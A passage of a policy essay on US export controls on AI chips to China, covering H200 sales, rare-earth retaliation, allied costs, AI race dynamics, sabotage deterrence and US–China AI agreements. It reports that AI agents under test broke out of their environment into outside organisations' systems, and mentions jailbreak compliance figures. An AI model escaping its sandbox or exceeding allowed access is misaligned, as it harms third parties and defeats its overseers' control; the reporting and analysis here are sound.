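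The coming year should provide better evidence of the controls' effect than the last four. Until now, stockpiled memory, rented chips and distillation have softened that effect. The memory is running out, data centres that serve Chinese companies must have licences by 17 February 2027, and American laboratories are making their models harder to copy. Because these changes coincide, a wider gap between American and Chinese models would not by itself show that chips were the cause. Comparing Chinese laboratories would help to isolate the role of chips. Moonshot depended heavily on rented Nvidia chips, so if chips limit progress, it should fall behind Chinese rivals that have plenty of their own.

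## Selling or denying: lost sales, dependence, retaliation and allies

Even if the controls slow China down, the harm to the United States could outweigh the benefit of the delay. American companies lose customers, China can withhold goods that American factories need, and allied governments have to restrict their own exporters. Some opponents of the controls also argue that selling China chips would weaken its position more than denying them would. The H200 chip is the best available test of that claim, because in 2026 Washington permitted its sale and Beijing kept most of the chips out.

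### The case for selling

Nvidia is the main advocate of sales to China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025, made much the same case inside the White House. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also argued for sales, telling CNBC that July that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

Their first premise is that engineers who write for Nvidia's CUDA platform have to rework their software to move to Huawei's chips. As long as most Chinese engineers stay with CUDA, Huawei has fewer users to find its bugs and build its tools. But this dependence gives Washington leverage only if it can threaten to cut off the supply of chips, and each cutoff gives Chinese customers a reason to prepare for the next. A laboratory can also train its models on Nvidia's chips and run them for customers on Huawei's, so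 Huawei can grow even while Chinese researchers depend on CUDA.

Nvidia's accounts do not support the second premise, that Chinese sales pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call. Colette Kress, the finance chief, warned that Nvidia needed access to China to remain competitive, as Fortune (2025) reported. But in the quarter to July 2026, when hardly any licensed chips reached China, Nvidia made an operating profit of $64 billion after operating expenses of $8.2 billion, including research. A Chinese market of the size Huang described would add $12.5 billion of sales a quarter and, at Nvidia's gross margin of 75 per cent, about $9.4 billion of gross profit. That would benefit shareholders, but Nvidia can already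 afford far more research than it does.

The third premise is that denying China US chips creates a rival by leaving Huawei alone in a huge home market. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing can protect Huawei by limiting imports, whatever Washington allows. Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 chip is directly relevant to this claim.

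### A year of trying to sell the H200

Trump announced in December 2025 that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. He had met Xi in South Korea a few weeks earlier, and Huang had lobbied him for months. The US government was to collect 25 per cent of the value of each sale through a tariff on chips passing through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. Within days, Sacks told Bloomberg that China seemed to be rejecting the chips because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors.

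By May 2026 Washington had licensed about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia H200 chips. Each could buy up to 100,000, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. But China's economic planning agency also had to approve every purchase, and it approved very few. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that the number shipped so far was "trivial".

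Chinese officials relaxed a little that month, telling companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted the companies to favour Chinese processors for running finished models. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Regulators steered buyers toward keeping most of their allowance in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run so many chips. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there.

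Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping China its licensed Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. She also disclosed that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of these products in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

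Nvidia has not published the number of chips, but Chinese prices give a rough indication of it. In late October a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A university had just bought two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The table converts these prices at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

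| Price used | Cost per chip | Chips for $2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Server with eight chips, October 2025 | $37,000 | 65,000 |
| Single cards bought by a university, October 2026 | $65,000 | 37,000 |
| Server with eight chips, October 2026 | $112,000 | 21,000 |

Nvidia receives less per chip than any of these prices, because resellers add a margin and a server includes other parts. The 2025 price is probably the closest to Nvidia's own, since the shortage had not yet tripled it. At $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would cover 80,000 chips. A reasonable estimate is therefore 65,000 to 80,000 chips, or 7 to 9 per cent of the roughly 880,000 that BIS had approved by May. This is consistent with reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia cannot have counted most of the Hong Kong stockpile as sold, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be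 only $4,000 each.

These sales were about 2 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. They would matter more to the buyers, because ten thousand H200s are about five times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

### Who depends on whom

Chinese companies still want American chips badly. They were willing to pay much more for an H200 server in October 2026 than a year earlier, although a worldwide shortage may explain part of the increase. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules. At list prices, the order was worth more than $35 billion, nearly fifteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the quarter. If Nvidia delivers the cards, it will have kept a large Chinese business without the H200.

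The Chinese government rationed the H200, whereas the case for selling assumes that Chinese companies choose their own suppliers. The government let in some chips for training, where Huawei's are weakest, and tried to reserve running models for Chinese suppliers. This gave Chinese laboratories some of the benefit of American chips while limiting Huawei's loss of customers, which is close to the opposite of what Lutnick wanted.

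Supporters of sales can answer that Beijing distrusts American chips because Washington has repeatedly withdrawn them, as it did with the H20 in 2025. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction offended Chinese leaders and contributed to their decision to discourage purchases of the H20. The H200 sales began more than three years after the first controls, so they can't show how Beijing would have treated American chips if Washington had never restricted them. But they do indicate that lifting a restriction does not restore the old dependence, at least within a year.

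The episode is also awkward for supporters of denial. BIS had approved enough H200s to match a year of Huawei's output, and Beijing did more than Washington to keep them out of mainland data centres. If Chinese leaders decide in 2027 that they need the computing power, current US licensing policy would let them import many of the chips.

### What American suppliers have lost

The best evidence on what export controls cost American companies in general comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues. They used supply-chain records to find the American suppliers of Chinese companies that Washington had placed under export controls. They then compared each supplier's share price after the announcement with the price expected from movements in the wider market.

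The average supplier lost about 2.5 per cent of its market value, or $857 million, and all the suppliers together lost about $130 billion. Affected companies also became less profitable, borrowed less from banks and employed fewer people. They were more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not under controls, and the researchers found no evidence that they replaced them with customers at home or in friendly countries.

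The comparison with the wider market makes a general fall in share prices an unlikely explanation for this result. But share prices reflect the losses investors expect, which may be larger or smaller than the actual losses, and most of these controls came before the AI boom. The findings apply better to an ordinary electronics supplier than to Nvidia, which now has more buyers than it can serve.

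*Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help to fund, estimates how losing all their Chinese customers would affect American chip companies. They would at first lose about $77 billion in annual sales and cut research by about $14 billion, or 24 per cent. This simulates a complete break, far more than the United States has imposed. The research cut equals 18 per cent of the lost sales, close to the share of revenue that the industry normally spends on research, so the estimate makes sense for companies that set their research budgets as a share of sales and cannot find other buyers.

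Some losses show up directly in company accounts. When BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips and components it had ordered for China. Lam Research, which makes chipmaking equipment, expected the October 2022 controls to cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023. Chinese factories then bought so much less advanced equipment that China accounted for about 42 per cent of Lam's revenue in the year to June 2024. Lam would lose much more from a ban on that equipment than it did from the rules on advanced tools.

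How much the United States loses when a chip sale to China falls through depends on whether someone else buys the chip. In November 2025 Nvidia said that cloud companies had sold out of computing capacity, and Nvidia's revenue has doubled since then. When chips are that scarce, other customers can buy most of what China does not, and Nvidia loses only the difference in price. Chips already built for China are harder to sell elsewhere, because other buyers may prefer to wait for newer ones. Nvidia was reportedly holding roughly 500,000 H200s for Chinese customers, which would be worth $15 billion at $30,000 each.

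### What China can withhold

Lost sales are a small loss compared with the harm China can do in return. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. In April 2025, days after Trump announced tariffs on almost every country, Beijing began requiring licences to export several of them. Car and chip manufacturers depend on these metals, and *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes how the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe.

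China went much further that October, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies owned by listed ones. Its new measures were in effect a Chinese version of the American foreign direct product rule. A foreign manufacturer could need a Chinese licence to export a product in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. Officials were to examine applications involving advanced chips case by case.

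Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea a few weeks later. China paused the October measures for a year but kept the licensing it had introduced in April, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. Each government thus used its export controls to bargain away the other's. The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in September and extended it to 10 January 2027 (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). The two sides also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods (*China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks*, The Straits Times, 2026). On 9 November, China extended its own pause to the same January date (*China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, AsiaOne, 2026).

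Cutting off rare earths does damage faster than cutting off chips. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy new chips keeps using the ones it has and falls behind over months or years, while a car factory that runs out of rare-earth magnets stops within weeks. Washington is therefore likely to feel pressure to compromise first, even if chip controls do more damage to China in the long run. New mines and refineries outside China would reduce China's advantage, but they take years to build.

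Lutnick argued against acting on suspected smuggling mainly because he feared retaliation. The November rule on rented computing power partly tested that fear. Commerce announced it on the 16th, two days before Trump reached Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", and its foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" and accused Washington of departing from what the two countries had agreed. But Xi welcomed Trump as planned, and the immediate trade war that Lutnick had predicted did not follow. China may still not accept the next rule, and Beijing may be saving its response for the talks over the January deadline.

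Beijing has also begun building a system to control exports of AI itself. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that developers have already published. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

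This is mild retaliation because it does not affect the open-weight models that foreigners have already downloaded. China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain free to export and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. The draft could matter more for future models. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, but officials would still have a say over them and could delay a release during a dispute.

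### Allies and the countries in between

Allied governments face the same trade-off between selling and denying, but have less influence over American policy. CoCom's members quarrelled bitterly over a gas pipeline when they had far less trade at risk than allies now have with China.

The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China and, since 2023, has also required licences for some of the older deep-ultraviolet ones. China still supplied about 36 per cent of ASML's sales in 2024, so each further restriction costs the country's most valuable company a good deal of revenue. In September 2025, a day after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars. China quickly responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. The chips were cheap and old-fashioned, but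 Europe had no quick substitute for them, and carmakers on several continents soon warned of shortages. The Dutch suspended their order in November.

Japan imposed export controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The rules do not name China, which makes them easier to defend as ordinary security policy. Japan has sought other rare-earth suppliers since 2010, when Chinese shipments largely stopped during a dispute over islands. It is probably better prepared for Chinese pressure than the Netherlands, but its toolmakers also rely heavily on Chinese customers.

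**South Korea** is more exposed because Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China that use American equipment. For some years Washington gave those factories standing permission to import it, but in 2025 BIS replaced that permission with one-year approvals. American officials could cut off equipment to plants in which the companies have invested billions of dollars, and Beijing could punish the same plants if Seoul cooperated too closely with Washington. Both companies also lost Chinese customers because of the American controls on high-bandwidth memory, though American demand has made up for much of that loss.

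The November rule's broader licence requirement also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of the five is trying to contain China. Several have sought investment in data centres, where Chinese companies have been among the largest tenants, and operators who built for those tenants could lose them.

The exemption for American-owned companies will make the rule harder to defend in these countries. Washington has a security reason for the exemption, because it can punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one, but a Malaysian minister could reasonably see it as protection for American cloud companies. Malaysia had already tried to cooperate. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export or re-export American AI chips from its territory.

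Until Huawei has enough chips to export, Washington could reward governments that police diversion well, for example with faster licences for local firms. If it offers them only restrictions, they will have good reason to welcome a Chinese supplier when one can deliver.

### Treasury against Commerce

The American government has not settled which of these drawbacks it is more willing to accept. *Newsweek Reports Rift in Trump Administration Over Nvidia Chip Sales to China* (2026), from Newsroom America, summarises a Newsweek report that describes the dispute as one between two theories. Bessent wants to limit China's access to protect the American lead, while Lutnick believes that sales can make China dependent on American suppliers. This division oversimplifies both positions, because Bessent sees no need for further limits on older Nvidia chips, and the argument that officials attribute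 to Lutnick in the Megaspeed affair was about retaliation rather than dependence.

Their roles are also the reverse of what one might expect. Bessent pressed for action against diversion even though he negotiates the truce with He Lifeng and would have to repair it if it broke down. He presumably judged that the truce could survive such action. Personal rivalry may play some part, since both men wanted to be Treasury secretary when Trump returned to office.

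Sources quoted in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) said that White House and intelligence officials had been urging Commerce to act against Megaspeed since autumn 2025, and that Lutnick had spent the year "undoing" their efforts. When others raised the company at meetings of deputies, Kessler reportedly said the decision was Lutnick's. The New York Times reported that Kessler had stopped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened, but a person familiar with the investigation told Catalini and Rugaber that Nvidia had not intervened. Bessent told CNBC that his deputy had been pushing for the listing for months.

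Bessent's side won the two decisions that followed, on rented computing power and on Megaspeed's listing. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing would stop the company from buying AI chips. BIS had left out a footnote that usually extends such listings to goods made abroad, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS replied that its existing rules already cover every advanced AI chip, wherever it is made. That seems right, given how the foreign direct product rule works.

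Trump has given each side something. He publicly defended Lutnick as careful not to upset China, and told reporters that relations with Beijing were very good (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*). Hours before Commerce listed Megaspeed, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, the most prominent advocate of sales, after senior officials told it that his return posed no threat to national security (Xinhua, *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director*, 2026). The January policy that allows H200 sales is still in force, although Nvidia is not using it.

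Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. China's pause on its October rare-earth measures and the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule both end on 10 January. To extend the truce, Trump may have to promise Xi no further chip controls, and Bessent, who wanted the last ones, would negotiate the terms.

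## Whether denial makes conflict or accidents more likely

The last premise in the case for denial is that keeping chips from China does not increase the overall risk of war or accidents. Critics and supporters of denial mostly agree that a close race to build powerful AI would be dangerous. Critics say denial makes the race more hostile, while supporters say a long enough American lead would leave time for caution.

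### The racing argument

The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. American politicians talk of containing China in AI, and Chinese leaders conclude that Washington means to hold their country down. Each government comes to expect the worst of the other.
2. Laboratories on both sides spend less time making their models safe, because they fear that the other side will use the time to overtake them.
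3. Agreement becomes harder, because each government expects the other to cheat and to gain a great deal by it.

Public statements on both sides show the mistrust. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* finds this zero-sum view common among American policymakers and think tanks. Chinese state media and commentators took Washington's proposal for AI talks as a sign that the Americans feared losing, and they predicted tighter controls, Asia Times (2026) reported. The November rule on rented computing power later tightened controls, as they had predicted.

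The effect on safety work is often described as a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each lab would prefer that all slow down, but each does better by continuing no matter what the others do, so they all continue. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed a petition for slower development, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

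A prisoner's dilemma may be too pessimistic a model of the AI race. If an AI accident would hurt the winner as badly as the loser, a country that is confident its rival will slow down does best by slowing down too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Reassurance can be enough to make both sides hold back in a stag hunt, whereas a prisoner's dilemma requires enforcement. Talk of containment therefore does more harm in a stag hunt, because it undermines the confidence that restraint depends on.

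It is harder to show that chip denial itself has made anyone less careful. American laboratories would be racing one another even if China had no chips. Chinese laboratories appear to do less safety testing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that only three of the thirteen top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8 per cent for American models. A shortage of chips could contribute to this, since laboratories need computing power for tests as well as for training. But lighter regulation, less experience or different priorities would also explain these figures.

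### A lead as room for caution

Anthropic also fears a race but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. The company thinks tighter chip controls and action against distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also expects talks with China to go best if the United States negotiates from a position of strength. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, though that does not make its argument wrong.

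The two camps therefore disagree about whether denial can produce a lead long enough for the leader to feel safe, and whether the leader would then use that lead to proceed more cautiously.

The claim about negotiation is only half convincing. If China wants a treaty partly because it is behind, as Dodge and Hochberg believe, a longer American lead would give Beijing more reason to negotiate but Washington less. The September summit fitted this pattern. Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

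### What a few months would buy

Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks safety researchers could greatly reduce the risk of disaster with an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks doing so will take many years (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The table compares these estimates with two possible leads, counting "many years" as five.

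| Time needed for safety work | With a 7-month lead | With a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 months short | 12 months to spare |
| 2 years | 17 months short | Just enough |
| 5 years | 53 months short | 36 months short |

If Amodei is right, the present lead is too short, but the longest lead Anthropic hopes for would be enough. If Lifland is right, no lead that denial could plausibly produce would be enough, and the United States would need an agreement with China.

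Chinese laboratories learn a good deal from American models, so an American slowdown would probably slow them too, especially if American companies kept their best models to themselves. The table is based on the assumption that Chinese laboratories would keep up their pace while American ones slowed down.

Even a short lead leaves time for smaller precautions. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. According to Lifland's modelling, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. With a seven-month lead, the United States could accept these delays and still be ahead. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait. If the company kept this up, Lifland expects it would delay the automation of AI research by about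 two weeks and that of office work by about four. These are median forecasts with wide ranges.

A national lead does not help a laboratory that slows down alone, because its American competitors are much less than seven months behind. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support to be legal. Despite competition with China, Amodei announced a slowdown in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also scaled back development that month. But unless Washington or the companies agree on common rules, American laboratories are likely to use the extra months gained through chip controls to race each other.

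Lifland and Amodei also disagree about what to do first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would try to slow China down only if the negotiations failed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei rejects a pause and wants Washington to try to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls". His approach keeps the US lead if talks fail, but Beijing would have to cooperate with a government that is still restricting its access to chips.

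### Deterrence by sabotage

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. One answer is that China would try to wreck the American projects first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a strategy on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works like this:

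1. A country that alone possessed superintelligent AI could invent weapons faster than anyone could answer them, perhaps including a defence against nuclear missiles.
2. Its rivals could not rely on promises of good behaviour, so they would treat an attempt to build such a system as a threat to their survival.
3. The most plausible route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. This requires huge data centres, which rivals can find and attack.
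4. The rivals threaten to disable the project before it succeeds, and a government that believes them does not try.

The possible attacks range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Governments would start with the mildest and escalate only if the project continued. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM depends on acting first.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answer the main critics. Iskander Rehman and colleagues had objected that a government loses its AI project whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so it might as well try. A simple calculation shows the force of this. Let *V* be the value of success compared with stopping, *C* the extra cost of suffering sabotage compared with stopping, and *p* the chance of getting through without sabotage.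 Trying is worthwhile if

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If *V* is 100 and *C* is 5, a government should try whenever *p* is above about 5 per cent. Threats of sabotage therefore deter only if sabotage is nearly certain to work or costs the victim much more than the project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats are useful even when they do not stop a rival, because the rival must spend heavily on protecting its data centres and has a reason to avoid the riskiest methods. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to slow a project, which is a weaker result than deterring it.

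Rivals would also find it hard to time an attack. David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. Even if they are right, rivals must recognise when the recursion has begun. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes the use of AI to improve AI as a broad spectrum, from routine coding to systems that build their successors unaided. A rival would struggle to tell from power use or satellite images how far along that spectrum a laboratory was, and could attack too early or too late.

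The greatest danger is that sabotage leads to war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that superintelligence would tempt rivals to attack anyway, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make that temptation safer to manage. They compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, but that comparison has become less reassuring since the United States and Iran went to war in 2026. China, unlike Iran, also has nuclear weapons.

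If MAIM describes governments' motives correctly, completely denying China chips would be dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. China is far from that position while its models are only months behind. A longer American lead would give American laboratories more time for safety work, but it would also give China a stronger motive to sabotage them and less to lose if Washington sabotaged Chinese projects in return.

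### Would denial endanger Taiwan?

TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, mostly in Taiwan, so a war there could cut off the chips that American AI depends on. Some people conclude that denying China advanced chips makes a Chinese attack more likely, because China would have less to lose. A war would also cut off Chinese companies that can buy TSMC's best chips, but once Washington has blocked those sales, the damage would fall mainly on the United States and its allies.

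The incentive looks smaller when installed chips are counted as well as new ones, because the installed chips would keep working. If a war stopped TSMC's factories in Taiwan but spared China's, Huawei could go from making a small fraction of Nvidia's output to being one of the world's largest suppliers of AI chips. By ChinaTalk's estimate, China had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about a million of them rented abroad. A war would probably end the renting and leave China with 1.8 million, or about 9 per cent of what the leading designers had produced. China could stop the US lead from growing, but the United States would keep a large advantage for several years.

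China would be unlikely to gain working factories by invading Taiwan. TSMC needs a steady supply of foreign parts, chemicals and technical support, which the United States and its allies would cut off. TSMC's engineers might also flee or refuse to work.

Supporters of denial can argue that the controls make an attack less likely by slowing the Chinese armed forces. That effect is probably modest, since most military uses of AI do not need the best models. Trade is a stronger restraint. McFaul argues that China has more to lose by invading while it depends on foreign trade. This applies to food, fuel and export markets as well as chips, and Chinese companies still buy many less advanced chips from Taiwan. Controls limited to AI leave most of that restraint in place, whereas full decoupling would remove much of it.

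China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the dispute over AI, and its leaders must weigh the military odds, politics on the island and the likely American response. Chip denial probably does little to make an invasion more or less likely. That could change if they came to believe that American AI would soon make a successful invasion impossible, which would give them a reason to attack early.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

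Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They talked mostly about trade, but each meeting also added something on AI.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | New channels for dialogue | Announcements after the visit |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents and risks; faster work on military crisis communications | Announcements by both governments |
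| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military decisions, and other safeguards | An American official's account |

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by a US president in nine years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says it made discussion of AI more pragmatic. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was less sure what the new channels would accomplish. In July, reports said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead AI talks in September. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected the two sides to begin with basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

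The two governments announced the safety channel after the September summit, but descriptions of it differ. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) calls it a channel for handling AI-related incidents. According to ABC News, the White House described a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November. Amodei welcomed it as an incident reporting hotline. A hotline needs officials on duty who can identify a problem and answer within minutes, which scheduled meetings do not provide.

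The United States and China already need a hotline. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and got into the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face. If such agents had entered a Chinese bank's systems, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American attack. A prompt, credible explanation from Washington could prevent retaliation, whether or not the two countries agreed about chips.

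The evidence for the November understanding is weaker. The leaders met for about an hour in Shenzhen on the 19th (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), adds that the understanding included other safeguards but gives no details. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

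Bessent's two phrases describe different commitments. A rule for "any" military decision would forbid a drone to choose its own target after losing its radio link, but a rule for "major" actions might allow it. "Involved" is also vague. It could describe an officer who alone had to approve 1,000 AI-suggested targets in 24 hours, with 86 seconds for each. Without an agreed text, either government could adopt the reading that suits it.

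These results count against the strongest version of the racing argument. Commerce tightened the chip controls on 16 November, and the leaders still reached an understanding on military AI three days later. But so far neither side has accepted a limit that would slow its AI development. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both believe AI is valuable for competition.

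There are signs that Beijing's concern about AI risk goes beyond diplomatic language. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to a LessWrong post that month, "Trump on superintelligence", Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay shows that the Party is willing to have its officials read about the danger. It is weaker evidence of what Beijing would give up, since a country that is behind in AI also gains from persuading the leading country to slow down.

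### Could anyone check an agreement?

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on any AI treaty, and they think inspectors could not stop it because computing time, model parameters and engineering talent cannot be inspected. As historical warnings, they note that Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union broke arms control agreements, while the democracies kept their word. They also note that under Atoms for Peace, the civilian nuclear cooperation programme that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, technology and trained people sometimes ended up in weapons programmes.

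The German example instead shows that enforcement failed after verification had worked. Dodge and Hochberg themselves write that other governments knew about the violations but lacked the will to act. Arms control has also had successes. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors confirmed the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, although Washington later accused Russia of violating the treaty.

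Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles. Anthropic acknowledged in June that developers can conceal the training of an advanced model much more easily than a state can conceal large military infrastructure, according to DigiconAsia. Satellites can photograph the largest data centres but not the chips inside them. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site at between 36,000 and 141,000 H100-equivalents. If a treaty allowed 80,000, satellite images could not show whether Huawei was complying. Inspectors inside the building could count chips, and location checks could show whether any had left. Neither method would reveal what the chips were computing or find a site the inspectors did not know about.

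Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment agrees that a comprehensive treaty is out of reach for now. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (*Foreign Policy*, 2026), he recommends small agreements that do not depend on trust, covering extreme risks, crisis management and the development of verification tools. American and Chinese experts could compare general methods for testing models, keeping them inside their test environments and deciding who gets access to dangerous ones. They would withhold details of how to bypass safeguards or how their best models work.

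This partly answers the warning about Atoms for Peace. That programme supplied materials and training that a country could use to make weapons, while Singer would mainly share knowledge that helps a laboratory prevent accidents. The division is imperfect, because a laboratory that learns to control its models better can also deploy more powerful ones sooner. Still, the United States loses little if a Chinese laboratory copies a good method for keeping AI agents from attacking strangers, and it gains some protection from Chinese accidents.

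Most of Singer's programme is compatible with export controls, and much of Dodge and Hochberg's case against treaties does not apply to it. Each side benefits from answering a hotline honestly when its own model has caused an accident, since silence could bring retaliation. However, a country could gain by secretly breaking a limit on training, so the two governments would need inspectors, reliable counts of chips and a way to detect undeclared data centres before accepting one. They could begin joint work on those tools while the chip controls remain in force.

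## Whether Congress understands the technology it regulates

In 2018 Congress left nearly all the technical choices about chip controls to BIS, and it now wants some of that power back. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released a defence bill of more than 4,000 pages. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips.

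### What a member needs to know

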